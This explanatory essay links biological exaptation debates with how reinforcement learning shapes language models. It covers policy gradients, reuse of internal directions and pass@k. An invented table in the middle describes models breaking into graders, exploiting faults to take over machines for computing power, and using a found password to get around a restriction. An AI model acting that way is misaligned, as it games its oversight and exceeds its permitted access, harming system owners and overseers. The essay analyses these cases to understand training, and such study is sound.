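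Comparing the spotted hyena with its relatives does not show whether female dominance or male-like genitals came first. According to *Female Genital Variation Far Exceeds That of Male Genitalia*, the spotted hyena is the only one of the four living species in the hyena family with these genitals. Its females are also dominant, while the two relatives that Racey and Skinner measured have neither trait. Biologists therefore have no living hyena with only one of the two traits to compare.

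Conley notes in *Spotted hyaenas and the sexual spectrum* that female elephants also have a long clitoris that is hard to tell from a male's flaccid penis. The spotted hyena's clitoris is unusual in having a large amount of erectile tissue and in becoming erect during greetings. If selection for greeting altered the organ at all, it more likely affected the erectile tissue than the organ's general size. The tissue would then be a secondary adaptation, but its usefulness in greeting is not enough to show that selection favoured it for that reason.

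### What an exaptation claim has to show

The hyena dispute concerned one organ, but in 1991 Gould made a much broader claim about the human mind. He argued that the brain grew large for some adaptive reason and that its complexity then produced thousands of side effects, including religion, reading, writing, the arts, commerce and war. He called such side effects spandrels, after the spaces left over between the structural parts of a building, and thought they far outnumbered the mind's adaptations.

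Buss and colleagues, writing as evolutionary psychologists, replied that a list of supposed exaptations can be as speculative as the stories about adaptation that Gould attacked. They accepted that the concept was useful but wanted its users to meet the same standards as everyone else. A researcher who calls religion an exaptation, for example, should specify:

- which adaptations or by-products people or natural selection co-opted to produce religion
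- whether natural selection did the co-opting, or some existing human motive
- how religion helps people survive or reproduce, if it does.

It matters what did the co-opting, because people can put a trait to a new use without selection playing any part. The human hand did not evolve to hold a tennis racket. Explaining why people play tennis requires understanding both the hand's grip and their motives, such as a wish for friends or status. Reading and writing are also probably too recent for selection to have co-opted any trait for them. Buss and colleagues counted such activities as exaptations only if they had a biological function. Otherwise, they called them novel uses or functionless by-products.

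They also argued that exaptation does not reduce the importance of natural selection. Selection builds the adaptations that later change use and the adaptations that produce by-products. It usually has to modify a trait before the trait can do its new job well. Even a trait that needs no modification will tend to decay through mutation unless selection maintains it.

Andrews, Gangestad and Matthews (2003), in *Adaptationism*, set a more demanding test. They agreed with Gould that researchers should not accept adaptive stories without evidence, but they applied the same caution to the alternatives. They argued that to show a trait is best explained as an exaptation, a spandrel or the result of a constraint, a researcher must consider, test and systematically reject adaptationist hypotheses, which explain the trait by selection for a particular use.

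This proposal drew 31 commentaries. One of them, *Lack of evidentiary criteria for exaptations?* (2003), denied that Gould and his colleagues had failed to give criteria for accepting exaptations. In their reply, *Adaptationism, exaptationism, and evolutionary behavioral science*, Andrews and colleagues listed the meaning of "exaptation" among the issues the commentators had raised.

In *Exaptation Revisited*, published 15 years after Gould's death, Lloyd and Gould (2017) argued that evolutionary psychologists had turned exaptation into a version of adaptation. In the 1982 scheme, an exaptation has an effect, but Buss and colleagues required it to have a function. Gould himself had described exaptations in 1991 as features co-opted for their "current function", but Lloyd and Gould treated that wording as a slip. They also rejected a standard of evidence as inappropriate and based on an adaptationist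 worldview.

Part of this disagreement is about what selection has to do before a useful result counts as a function, and it can persist even when both sides accept the same history. Suppose that skull sutures arose without regard to birth, and that selection now maintains them by removing any mutation that makes them close too early for a safe delivery. For Buss and colleagues, that is enough to give the sutures a new function. For Lloyd and Gould, the sutures would still be an exaptation with an effect, because selection for birth did not build them.

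The disagreement over evidence matters more in practice. Williams put the burden of proof on anyone who claimed an adaptation, whereas Andrews and colleagues require anyone who favours an exaptation to rule out the adaptationist explanations. If that means every possible adaptationist explanation, nobody can meet the requirement, because Buss and colleagues say that a researcher may propose a new hypothesis about a trait's function when one fails.

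A fairer test is to compare specific explanations without favoring either in advance. In the hyena's case, both explanations were plausible, because Kruuk's came from a real use of the genitals and Gould and Vrba's came from a well-known effect of hormones. Experiments revealed a serious fault in Gould and Vrba's by-product explanation only because it predicted what would happen without androgens.

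Looking for adaptations can still be productive. Buss and colleagues list 30 findings about people that this approach helped researchers make. In *The Evidentiary Standard of Special Design is a Little Bit Like Heaven*, Schaller (2002) thought the idea of special design especially useful even when researchers cannot convincingly demonstrate it. But a hypothesis can lead to a discovery about how people behave now and still be wrong about how the behaviour evolved.

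### The case against the word

Some critics accept that traits change their use but see no need for a special term. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that every adaptation is an exaptation, because "no function is eternal". He wrote that any adaptation, traced back far enough, came from a structure that had a different use or none. Wings came from forelegs, which came from fins. If so, the term does not separate some adaptations from others.

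Mayer makes a similar argument in more anatomical detail. In his account, the front legs of certain dinosaurs became adapted for flight, and the resulting wings became adapted for swimming as the penguin's flippers. He prefers to call this "sequential adaptation". He argues that calling the flipper an exaptation treats it as a single unanalysed thing, when it consists of many bones, muscles and behaviours with a long history. He also thinks the term misleads people by suggesting that something other than selection produced the change.

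Larson, Stephens and colleagues add in *Exapting Exaptation* that several selection pressures usually act on a trait at once, and that their relative importance shifts from place to place and over time. An early feather may have provided both warmth and display, with one use gradually becoming more important than the other. There would then be no single moment when the feather stopped being an adaptation for one use and became an exaptation for the other.

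Larson and colleagues also found that most evolutionary biologists do without the word. They compared how many articles on evolutionary biology from 1993 to 2012 mentioned exaptation with how many mentioned adaptation. Exaptation's share had been falling since 1997. This is evidence that the term did not catch on, but biologists can study changes of use without it, as Mayer does.

Dennett's objection is strongest against anyone who calls a trait an exaptation without naming its use. Lloyd and Gould insist on naming it. Feathers that were selected for warmth could at the same time have been an exaptation for early flight in some dinosaurs, but not an exaptation for warmth. Lloyd and Gould therefore correct the 1982 paper's remark that adaptations and exaptations partly overlap, saying that the two sets don't overlap for any one use.

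Whether a trait counts as an exaptation depends on the period as well as the use. The first feathers used in flight were exaptations for it, but any hooklets that selection added later to improve flight were adaptations from the start. Dennett is right that the hooklets must have developed from something older, but that older structure is a different trait. Biologists can therefore use both terms without making every adaptation an exaptation, as long as they name the part, the use and the period.

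This also answers part of Mayer's criticism. Gould and Vrba did break traits into parts. For example, they separated the black heron's wing from the posture that turns it into a sunshade. They could accept everything Mayer says about the penguin and add that the wing was an exaptation for swimming before selection reshaped it. The word "exaptation" adds little in that case. It is more useful for traits such as skull sutures, which on Darwin's account did not begin as adaptations for anything, so "sequential adaptation" does not describe their history.

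The timing problem remains, because when selection for an old use and a new one overlapped for a long time, the difference between adaptation and exaptation becomes a matter of degree. Buss and colleagues concede this in their reply to Dennett, but still think it is worth asking how much of a trait was already there when its new use began. The answer can explain otherwise odd details, such as the features of a flying bird's feathers that serve only to keep it warm.

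### A revised definition

Larson and colleagues propose to keep the word but change what it covers. They noticed that it had been more successful in the history of technology, where it is often easy to tell what an object was first used for and when someone put it to a new use. Engineers developed the magnetron, a source of microwaves, for radar, and others later used it to heat food. Carnival performers in Trinidad made steel drums out of 55-gallon oil containers. French farmers who had replaced their horses with tractors used the old horseshoes to fasten gates.

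In each case a person saw a new use for an existing thing and chose to adopt it. Larson and colleagues would reserve "exaptation" for changes like these, in which someone unambiguously and intentionally reassigns a function, and call everything that results from blind selection "adaptation". This division is not the same as the one between culture and biology. New uses for old bits of grammar would not count as exaptations if they arose without anyone intending them. Selective breeding can count, because breeders choose traits for their own purposes. For example, selection maintains camouflaging coat colours in wild boar, but people have bred domestic pigs in many colours.

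This definition is easier to apply to inventions, but it excludes the cases for which Gould and Vrba coined the word. Feathers, skull sutures and the bacterium's citrate transporter would become adaptations in their new uses, because nobody intended the change. Biologists would again have one term for both traits that selection built for a use and traits that merely turned out to serve it. Larson and colleagues acknowledge the irony that the new definition requires foresight, when Gould and Vrba wanted to avoid any suggestion of it.

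The revised definition also reverses the approach of Buss and colleagues. Both papers distinguish changes caused by selection from changes people make deliberately. Buss and colleagues apply "exaptation" to the change in feathers but not to the use of a hand to play tennis. Under the revised definition, the change in feathers no longer qualifies, but a deliberate new use can. Readers therefore need to know which definition a writer is using.

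Despite these disputes, a trait's present usefulness remains an unreliable guide to its origin. Buss and colleagues point out that a benefit that arose after a trait did cannot explain why the trait exists. Mayer rejects the word "exaptation" but still reconstructs the history of the penguin's flipper from fossils and anatomy, because watching a penguin swim would not reveal that its ancestors flew.

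## What does it mean to say that a model was trained for something?

Saying that a model was trained for something can mean that its developers intended it, that the training score measured it, or that training in fact made it more likely. Often all three are true. If developers want working programs and score each program by running it, the model will usually write more programs that work. When the score measures something its designers did not have in mind, the first meaning does not apply, though the other two may.

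OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT after that model's launch. OpenAI traced much of this to "Nerdy", a personality that users could select. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins.

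The developers intended a playful, enthusiastic style and encouraged it with a reward signal, a score for how well an answer fitted the personality. For the same training tasks, OpenAI compared answers that contained the words "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, answers with those words tended to score higher.

OpenAI applied this score only when the Nerdy personality was switched on, but creature words became more common by nearly the same proportion when it was off. The company thinks the habit spread further when later training used the model's own answers as examples to imitate. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did.

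Nobody at OpenAI intended the model to talk about goblins. In the Nerdy setting, answers that mentioned goblins tended to score higher. Training also made the model more likely to mention them outside that setting, where the Nerdy score did not apply.

### Selection for a property and selection of it

In 1984 the philosopher Elliott Sober explained a similar distinction with a children's toy, in a passage reproduced on the blog Hodges' Model (2017). The toy is a closed cylinder containing a stack of discs, with smaller holes in each disc than in the one above. When someone puts in balls of several sizes and shakes the cylinder, only the smallest balls reach the bottom. Balls of the same size also have the same colour. If the smallest are green, shaking brings the green balls to the bottom, although the toy sorts by size alone.

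Sober would say that there was selection *of* green balls but selection *for* small ones. *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober, 2008) defines both terms for biology. There is selection for a trait if having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better. There is selection of a trait if organisms with it have higher average fitness than those without it, whatever the cause.

Sober was replying to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who doubted that natural selection could favour one of two traits that always occur together, because nature, unlike a breeder, can't have one of them in mind. Sober answered that two such traits can still differ in what they cause. In the toy, a ball's size determines whether it falls through, and its colour has no effect. A large green ball would get stuck and a small red one would fall through, even if nobody ever put such balls in.

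In training, there is selection for the property that the score measured, and selection of any behaviour that became more common along with it. Developers can often run the equivalent of Sober's test by changing one feature of an answer and scoring it again. OpenAI's comparison was weaker, because answers that mentioned goblins may also have been more playful in other ways. The score could have favoured the playfulness, and goblins could have become more common only because playful answers tended to mention them. Replacing "goblin" with a duller noun and scoring the otherwise identical answers again would help to settle this.

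A score also cannot distinguish between two motives that produce the same behaviour in training. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposes a "behavioral selection model", which predicts that AIs will have motives that training selects because of the behaviour those motives produce. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on what motivated it. For example, a model might repair programs because it is disposed to help the user or to pass tests. Both dispositions earn the same score as long as passing the tests requires a real repair.

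The toy is misleading in one respect, because it selects by holding some balls back, and Luque (2016), in *From Toys to Games*, argues that selection need not remove anything. He imagines blue balls that each make two copies of themselves per generation and red balls that each make one. If the first generation has one ball of each color, the sixth has 243 blue balls and 32 red ones, although no ball has disappeared. Reinforcement learning is closer to this version, since it gradually makes some actions more probable than others.

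### What a high score does to the rest of an attempt

Many forms of reinforcement learning use a rule called the policy gradient. The "policy" is the model's set of probabilities for what to do next, and the "gradient" is the direction in which to adjust its parameters. For one attempt at a task, a simple version of the rule is:

Δθ = α × (r − r̄) × Σₜ ∇θ log πθ(aₜ | sₜ)

Here θ stands for the parameters and Δθ for the change to them. The score of the attempt is r, and r̄ is the average score of several attempts at the same task. The term πθ(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the model takes action aₜ in situation sₜ, where an action is usually one word or piece of a word. The gradient ∇θ log πθ(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more likely, Σₜ adds these directions over the attempt, and α sets the size of the step.

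The rule raises the probability of every action in an attempt that scores above average and lowers it for every action in one that scores below. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) compares this to learning from examples, where the examples are the model's own actions, weighted by how well they turned out. Subtracting the average makes the adjustments less erratic. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that subtracting a baseline of this kind does not change their expected direction, as long as the baseline does not depend on the action taken.

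The formula does not identify which actions earned the score. *InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) notes that steps with no role in reaching a solution may therefore become more likely, while correct steps in a failed attempt may become less likely.

For example, suppose a model makes ten attempts to repair the same program. At one point in each attempt, it may open a settings file that it does not need. Let q be the probability that it opens the file, and suppose that a single parameter controls it:

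q = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

The model starts with q = 0.4 and opens the file in four of the ten attempts. Five repairs pass the tests and score 1, and the other five score 0, so the average is 0.5. Three of the four attempts that open the file pass, but only two of the six that don't open it pass.

For this parameter, ∇θ log π equals 1 − q, or 0.6, when the model opens the file, and −q, or −0.4, when it does not. Multiplying by the score minus the average gives the push from each attempt:

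| Kind of attempt | Number | Score minus average | Push on θ per attempt | Total push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the file and passed | 3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.9 |
| Opened the file and failed | 1 | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Left the file alone and passed | 2 | +0.5 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Left the file alone and failed | 4 | −0.5 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| All attempts | 10 | | | +1.0 |

The average push is 0.1, so with a step size of 1, θ rises from about −0.41 to −0.31, and the probability of opening the file rises from 40% to 42.4%. The tests checked only whether the program worked, and opening the file did not help repair it. In Sober's terms, there was selection for passing the tests and selection of opening the file.

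Repeated over many batches of attempts, the effect depends on how often each kind of attempt passes. The expected push per attempt is:

q × (1 − q) × (pass rate with the file opened − pass rate without)

If the two pass rates are equal, the result is zero, because successful attempts strengthen the habit but the other attempts cancel this out on average. An unneeded action therefore spreads reliably only if it tends to accompany success. This might happen if the model sometimes explores a project thoroughly, opening more files and finding more faults as a result. If the pass rates stayed at 75% and 33%, the model would open the file nine times in ten after about 35 updates. If the difference in one batch was only luck, later batches might reverse it.

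Some methods spread credit less evenly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* contrasts simple methods, which give every word of an answer the same credit, with PPO, which uses a second model to estimate the expected score at each point. If that estimate is accurate, a useless step should earn little credit. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of such methods, calls equal credit "a crude approximation" but says it works for shorter attempts. In longer ones, equal credit gives an early wrong step the same penalty as dozens of correct steps after it.

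Yang and colleagues have the model compare a failed solution with a correct one, find the first mistake in the failed one, and propose a replacement for that step. They then train the model on the replacement. This helps with good steps in failed attempts, but it does not remove useless steps from successful ones.

### Sorting harmful uses by their history

When a model does harm with a skill, training may have rewarded that very use, or it may have rewarded the skill on a different task. The skill may also be a by-product, which never raised a score itself. In each case, either a user or the model may have redirected the skill. The table gives an invented example of each combination:

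| Training history | A user redirected the skill | The model redirected the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Training rewarded the use itself | Developers train a model to break into practice machines so that it can test security. A criminal has it break into a hospital's machines. | In training, a model raised its score by breaking into the machine that graded it. It later does the same to a grader at a customer's company. |
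| Training rewarded the skill for another task | A model learned to find faults in programs in order to repair them. A thief asks it to find a fault in a bank's software and exploit it. | Someone asks the same model to finish a slow calculation. It uses a fault to take over a neighbouring machine for extra computing power. |
| The skill was a by-product | A model learned to imitate writers' styles and, separately, to translate. No training task combined them. A fraudster has it forge letters from a colleague in a language she does not write. | While learning to repair programs, a model picked up a habit of searching settings files that never helped. It later finds a password in one and uses it to get around a restriction. |

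In biological terms, the rows correspond to adaptations, exaptations from earlier adaptations, and exaptations from by-products.

Whether training rewarded a use depends partly on how broadly one describes the use. In the first example, the developers rewarded the model for breaking into practice machines, not a hospital's. But if the score depended only on getting in, regardless of who owned the machine, then training selected for breaking in generally. If the developers had also deducted points whenever the model attacked a machine outside the exercise, attacking the hospital would be a different use from the one they rewarded.

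It can also be hard to separate the user's role from the model's, as when a user demands a result by any means and the model chooses a harmful one. It helps to record separately who set the goal and who chose the means. The person with the slow calculation asked only for an answer, unlike the thief in the table, who asked for a break-in.

By-products are easy to confuse with skills that training rewards indirectly. In *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models*, Nolfi (2023) argues that predicting text could teach a model to reason or to work out what other people believe because accurate prediction requires these skills. To predict what a character in a story will say next, a model has to keep track of what that character wants and knows, which may differ from what has happened in the story.

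Nolfi gives parallels from robotics. Groups of robots selected for finding food developed a way to communicate, and a robotic hand trained to solve a Rubik's cube learned to turn and shift objects with its fingers. He describes such abilities as side effects of trying to do something else. By Sober's definition, however, there was selection for them, because they helped produce the result the researchers rewarded. Similarly, if a model's grasp of people's beliefs improves its predictions, then training rewarded that skill because it helped the model predict text. The skill belongs in the middle row of the table, even if no developer thought of it.

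Nolfi adds that the more indirectly a skill is related to the rewarded task, the less likely it is to develop. He thinks prediction can still teach distantly related skills because prediction error is a very informative measure of what the model knows, written language is fairly predictable, and there is so much text to learn from. He also suggests that predicting human writing can teach only the kinds of ability people have, though a model might exceed people at them. Trial-and-error learning has no such limit. If he is right, a skill unknown to people is more likely to have come from reinforcement learning than from pretraining, but he offers this only as a hypothesis.

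### Old tasks and new functions

A skill may show signs of the task it came from. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) argues that language models show such signs of their pretraining, and compares this to human back pain. Walking upright strains our spines because the mammalian body evolved for walking on four legs.

McCoy and colleagues predicted that models would do better when the right answer was a likely piece of text, even in tasks where likelihood should not matter. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two leading models in 2023. One task was to decode a simple cipher by shifting every letter back a fixed number of places in the alphabet. GPT-4 got 51% of the answers right when the hidden message was a likely sequence of words and only 13% when it was an unlikely one. When it had to reverse a list of words, its accuracy fell from 97% for likely answers to 53% for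 unlikely ones.

One would expect these results if the models applied a skill at predicting text to other tasks. A program written to decode ciphers, by contrast, would do equally well with both kinds of message. But the study did not separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training. It analyzed only next-word prediction, on the grounds that this phase is much longer than post-training and probably shapes a model more. The models it tested are also old, so the size of the effect may be different today.

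McCoy and colleagues recommend thinking of a model that does mathematics as a "statistical next-word prediction system being used to solve math problems". Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, think such a description can leave too much out, because a thing's function can change. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner. Once children started playing with it, the manufacturer added colours and moulds and sold it as a toy, so now it is a toy. WD-40 was designed to drive water out of machine parts. Many people use it as a lubricant, but the company has hardly changed the basic product to suit them, so Grzankowski and colleagues say it is still just a water displacer.

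On this view, a new use gives a thing a new function only if people also develop it further for that use. Play-Doh was a wallpaper cleaner before it was reformulated as a toy, whereas WD-40 was put to new uses without being changed. Grzankowski and colleagues argue that post-training develops language models further when it optimises them to answer questions or give advice, which makes them more like Play-Doh.

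The same test applies to harmful uses. A thief who has a repair model break into a bank is putting it to a new use without changing it, as people do with WD-40 on a squeaky hinge. If later training rewards break-ins and the model gets better at them, the change resembles the colours and moulds added to Play-Doh, or a secondary adaptation in biology. The test is harder to apply when the reward is accidental. Play-Doh's manufacturer knew it was making a toy, but a model can get better at breaking into graders before its developers notice. Natural selection produces functions that nobody intended, so a scoring procedure presumably could too.

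This argument is compatible with what McCoy and colleagues found, because a system can have a new function and still show traces of an old one. Back pain in humans, for example, may be partly due to our descent from ancestors that did not walk upright.

### Where the comparison with evolution is weak

Grzankowski and colleagues point out a mathematical similarity between simple reinforcement learning and natural selection. Successful responses gain weight in a model much as successful types of organism gain a larger share of a population. But natural selection has no intentions, so Sober needed only two terms. Developers do have intentions, and they can change the tasks and scores if they dislike the result. After OpenAI found the cause of the goblins, it removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. Unlike anything in the history of feathers, the gap between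 what the developers wanted and what they scored was a mistake, and they could correct it.

Developers can also keep records of training. OpenAI could compare answers the model had given during training, track how often creature words appeared as training went on, and search the examples it used for GPT-5.5. Lenski's frozen bacteria give biologists something similar, but few other biological traits have such a complete record.

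Finding a cause can take time even with records. OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November, and GPT-5.5 started training before the company found the pattern's source. The word "goblin" is also easy to count. Attempts that broke into another machine would be much harder to find, because a break-in can take many forms and may look like ordinary programming. Even if developers found rewarded break-ins, they would still need experiments to learn whether the model gained its skill from them or already had it.

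## Does later training reuse what a model already had?

Later training reuses existing parts of a model, at least in the cases researchers have examined most closely. Some developers publish a model both before and after post-training, so researchers can look for a component in the earlier version and test whether it takes part in a new behaviour in the later one. Most of this work concerns mathematical reasoning in fairly small models. Researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning also gives a model new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable.

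### Reuse inside a network

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each one through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers for the token, called its activations, and the next layer works from that list. A *direction* is a pattern of change in these numbers, such as raising the first and lowering the second by half as much. For example, if the activations shift in the same direction whenever a text expresses doubt, that direction may represent doubt. A *circuit* is a set of connected parts of the model that together carry out a computation.

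Reuse means that a direction or circuit exists before a new behaviour appears and later helps produce it. Finding the component in a model before and after later training is not enough to show reuse, because the trained model might keep it without using it for the new behaviour. Researchers also have to change the component and see whether the behaviour changes.

One way to do this is *steering*, which means adding a direction to a model's activations while it writes:

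h′ = h + αv

Here h is the list of activations, v is the direction, and α sets how strongly to add v. If h is (0, 5), v is (2, −1) and α is 2, the new activations are (4, 3). Real lists contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

Later training can strengthen what a model already had or bypass it. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) cites a study in which further training strengthened a circuit that already kept track of the things a text mentions. It also cites a study in which training on pairs of better and worse answers left an existing ability in place but bypassed it.

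### A direction for backtracking

Reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer, often backtrack, meaning they abandon one approach and try another. They tend to mark this with words such as "Wait" or "Hmm". Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for the origin of this behaviour in two related models. The first, Llama-3.1-8B, is a base model, meaning it has had only pretraining, and it does not backtrack. The second, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, does. The Chinese company DeepSeek made it by training the Llama model to imitate solutions from R1, a larger reasoning model, a technique called *distillation*.

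The researchers had the distilled model work through 300 prompts and used GPT-4o to mark the sentences in which it backtracked. They then ran the same reasoning through both models and recorded activations at the tenth of 32 layers. To capture what led to the change of approach, they used activations from 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack, usually around the start of the previous sentence. They computed each model's direction by averaging these activations and subtracting the average over all sampled positions.

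The two directions were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74 (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated). Adding either direction to the distilled model's activations made it backtrack more, and the direction from the base model worked about as well as the other. Neither direction made the base model backtrack.

Ward and colleagues also tried random noise, the average activation, a stronger version of the model's own activations, and directions for other kinds of reasoning step. All of these had less effect, although noise alone produced some extra uses of "Wait". The base model's direction had no strong direct connection to words like "wait" in the model's output, so it was not just making those words more likely.

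The researchers measured backtracking by counting "wait" and "hmm", an imperfect method. They read the sentences this flagged and judged about 83% to be real backtracking. GPT-4o agreed that 63% of the flagged sentences were backtracking without steering, but only 48% at the higher steering strengths, so part of the measured increase may have been more of these words without more backtracking. The direction was also often present when the model did not backtrack and sometimes absent when it did. It is probably one of several components involved. The study covered only one pair of models.

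Even so, this is good evidence of reuse, because the direction existed before the behaviour and affected it afterwards. Nobody knows what the direction did in the base model, though Ward and colleagues suggest that it represents a more abstract concept that the two models use differently. Biologists knew what the citrate transporter in Lenski's bacteria did before its new use, but researchers can't yet say whether pretraining favoured the direction for another task or produced it as a by-product.

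### Old mechanisms and new timing

A team that included some of the same researchers tried to rebuild a reasoning model's advantage from behaviours its base model already had. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, made a hybrid of the two models in three steps:

- They sorted the sentences in the reasoning model's workings into between 5 and 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result. They did this with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes activations using only a few features at a time.
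- For each kind of step, they searched for a direction that would push the base model towards what the reasoning model wrote next.
- They let the base model write while the reasoning model read along. Where both preferred the same next token, the hybrid wrote it. Where they differed, the reasoning model's activations determined which kind of step was due, and the researchers steered the base model in the matching direction.

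The base model therefore supplied the steps, and the reasoning model supplied the timing. To measure the result, the team calculated how much of the gap between the two models the hybrid closed:

share recovered = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

For example, on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, one base model scored 61.1%, its reasoning version scored 95.8%, and the hybrid scored 81.8%, recovering about 60% of the gap between the other two.

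Across four models trained by reinforcement learning and three sets of problems, the hybrids recovered about 76% on average, while the researchers steered only about 5% to 12% of tokens. The paper's figure for distilled models is 11%, which matches the average of its results only if they include QwQ-32B, a model that had both kinds of training. Some of the results, including those on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, were:

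| Reasoning model | Base model | Later training | Recovered on GSM8K | Recovered on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning | 93.6% | 59.8% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Distillation | 31.8% | 14.8% |
| QwQ-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Imitation of worked examples, then reinforcement learning | 29.1% | 14.3% |
| R1-Distill-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Distillation | −3.4% | 1.2% |

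The difference makes sense given how the two methods work. Reinforcement learning strengthens some of the model's own outputs, so it tends to build on steps the model can already take. Distillation trains the model to copy another model, which may use steps the first has not learned.

The hybrid recovered almost nothing for the pair in the last row, which is the one Ward and colleagues studied. The two findings are compatible, because steering did not make that base model backtrack either. Distillation seems to have added a mechanism that uses a direction the base model already had. But Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their method may instead have failed to find the right directions for distilled models.

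The high figure for reinforcement learning should also be read with caution, because the base model was not working unaided. The hybrid consulted the reasoning model throughout, and the researchers fitted the directions to that model's writing. The directions themselves still mattered. When the team replaced them with random ones in two of the hybrids, both did worse than the base model alone. Applying the original directions to the wrong kinds of step cut recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%.

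The study covered mostly mathematical kinds of steps, so the finding may not carry over to other subjects. Knowing when to check a result is also a skill. If reinforcement learning taught the model when to use each step, it added something, even though the model could already perform the steps.

### Counting attempts with pass@k

A model's average score can't show whether training gave it a new ability. If the score rises from 30% to 60%, the model may be solving problems it could never solve before, or it may be solving the same ones more often. Researchers try to separate these by giving each model many attempts. The measure they use, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. They make n attempts, where n is at least k, count the c attempts that succeed, and calculate:

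pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts that all failed. The fraction is therefore the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n all failed.

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a problem and 5 are correct. Its pass@1 is 5%. If 10 of the 100 attempts are drawn at random, the chance that all 10 are wrong is C(95, 10) / C(100, 10), or about 0.58, so its pass@10 is about 42%. Researchers average these results over all the problems in a test.

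Pass@1 measures how reliably a model succeeds. Pass@k for a large k comes closer to measuring capability, because it counts solutions the model finds only rarely. But k can't be too large, since even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that reinforcement learning mostly does not add reasoning capacity. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, using mathematics, programming and problems about images. Their measure was pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the earlier versions caught up and then overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts.

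The table shows the pattern for Qwen2.5-7B on 821 mathematics problems that the researchers had kept out of its training:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 training steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 training steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 training steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The earlier version could also solve almost every problem that the trained version solved. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of them among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the earlier version had solved 19 of those.

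With so many attempts, a model might reach a correct number by bad reasoning. To check, the researchers read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest problems it had solved in one mathematics set. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of them, so lucky guesses do not explain the result. For programming and images, however, the earlier versions had already received some post-training, so those comparisons do not show that the abilities came from pretraining.

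The policy gradient rule suggests why new abilities might be rare. If every attempt at a problem fails, none scores above the average, and the rule leaves the model unchanged. So a model can learn from a problem under this rule only if it already solves that problem sometimes.

#### Gains that losses hide

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) objected in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that pass@256 can fall overall even while a model learns to solve new problems. In training, a model often makes eight attempts at each problem. If it succeeds one time in eight, its pass@256, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts, is already 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, which is almost exactly 1. Further training on that problem cannot noticeably raise this figure, but it does make the model favour fewer kinds of solution, which can make it fail at other problems.

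The team tracked problems that a base model with 7 billion parameters had failed in all 256 attempts. During ordinary reinforcement learning, the model became able to solve some of these, mostly early on, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports a similar result, in which the trained model could no longer solve 6.3% of the problems the base model could solve and newly solved 5.4%.

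Some of these gains may be luck. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts has about a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row, and it might then succeed in the next 256 without having learned anything. An experiment by Chen and colleagues provides better evidence. They trained the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. They scored each failure as −1 without subtracting the average, so the model learned to avoid its wrong answers, which made untried ones more likely. Its pass@256 rose above the base model's on two difficult tests. The study used one set of training problems and models of about this size, so it shows that reinforcement learning can extend what a small model solves, but not how often this happens in practice.

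#### Longer training

The training behind the table above lasted 450 steps. Other researchers have trained models for thousands of steps with ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), and *Aryabhata 2* (2026) describes ProRL's results as evidence that reasoning can keep improving for that long. *BroRL* (2025) argues that when such training does stall, the model is making too few attempts per problem. In its experiment, a stalled model with 1.5 billion parameters began to improve again when it made more attempts.

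A model that improves over a long training run may still just be getting more reliable at what it could already do. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) suggests why long training might also add abilities on unfamiliar tasks. During RLVR, models often stay so close to their starting point that their internal features hardly change. More training on tasks that a model first did badly may gradually move it away from that point and let it adapt.

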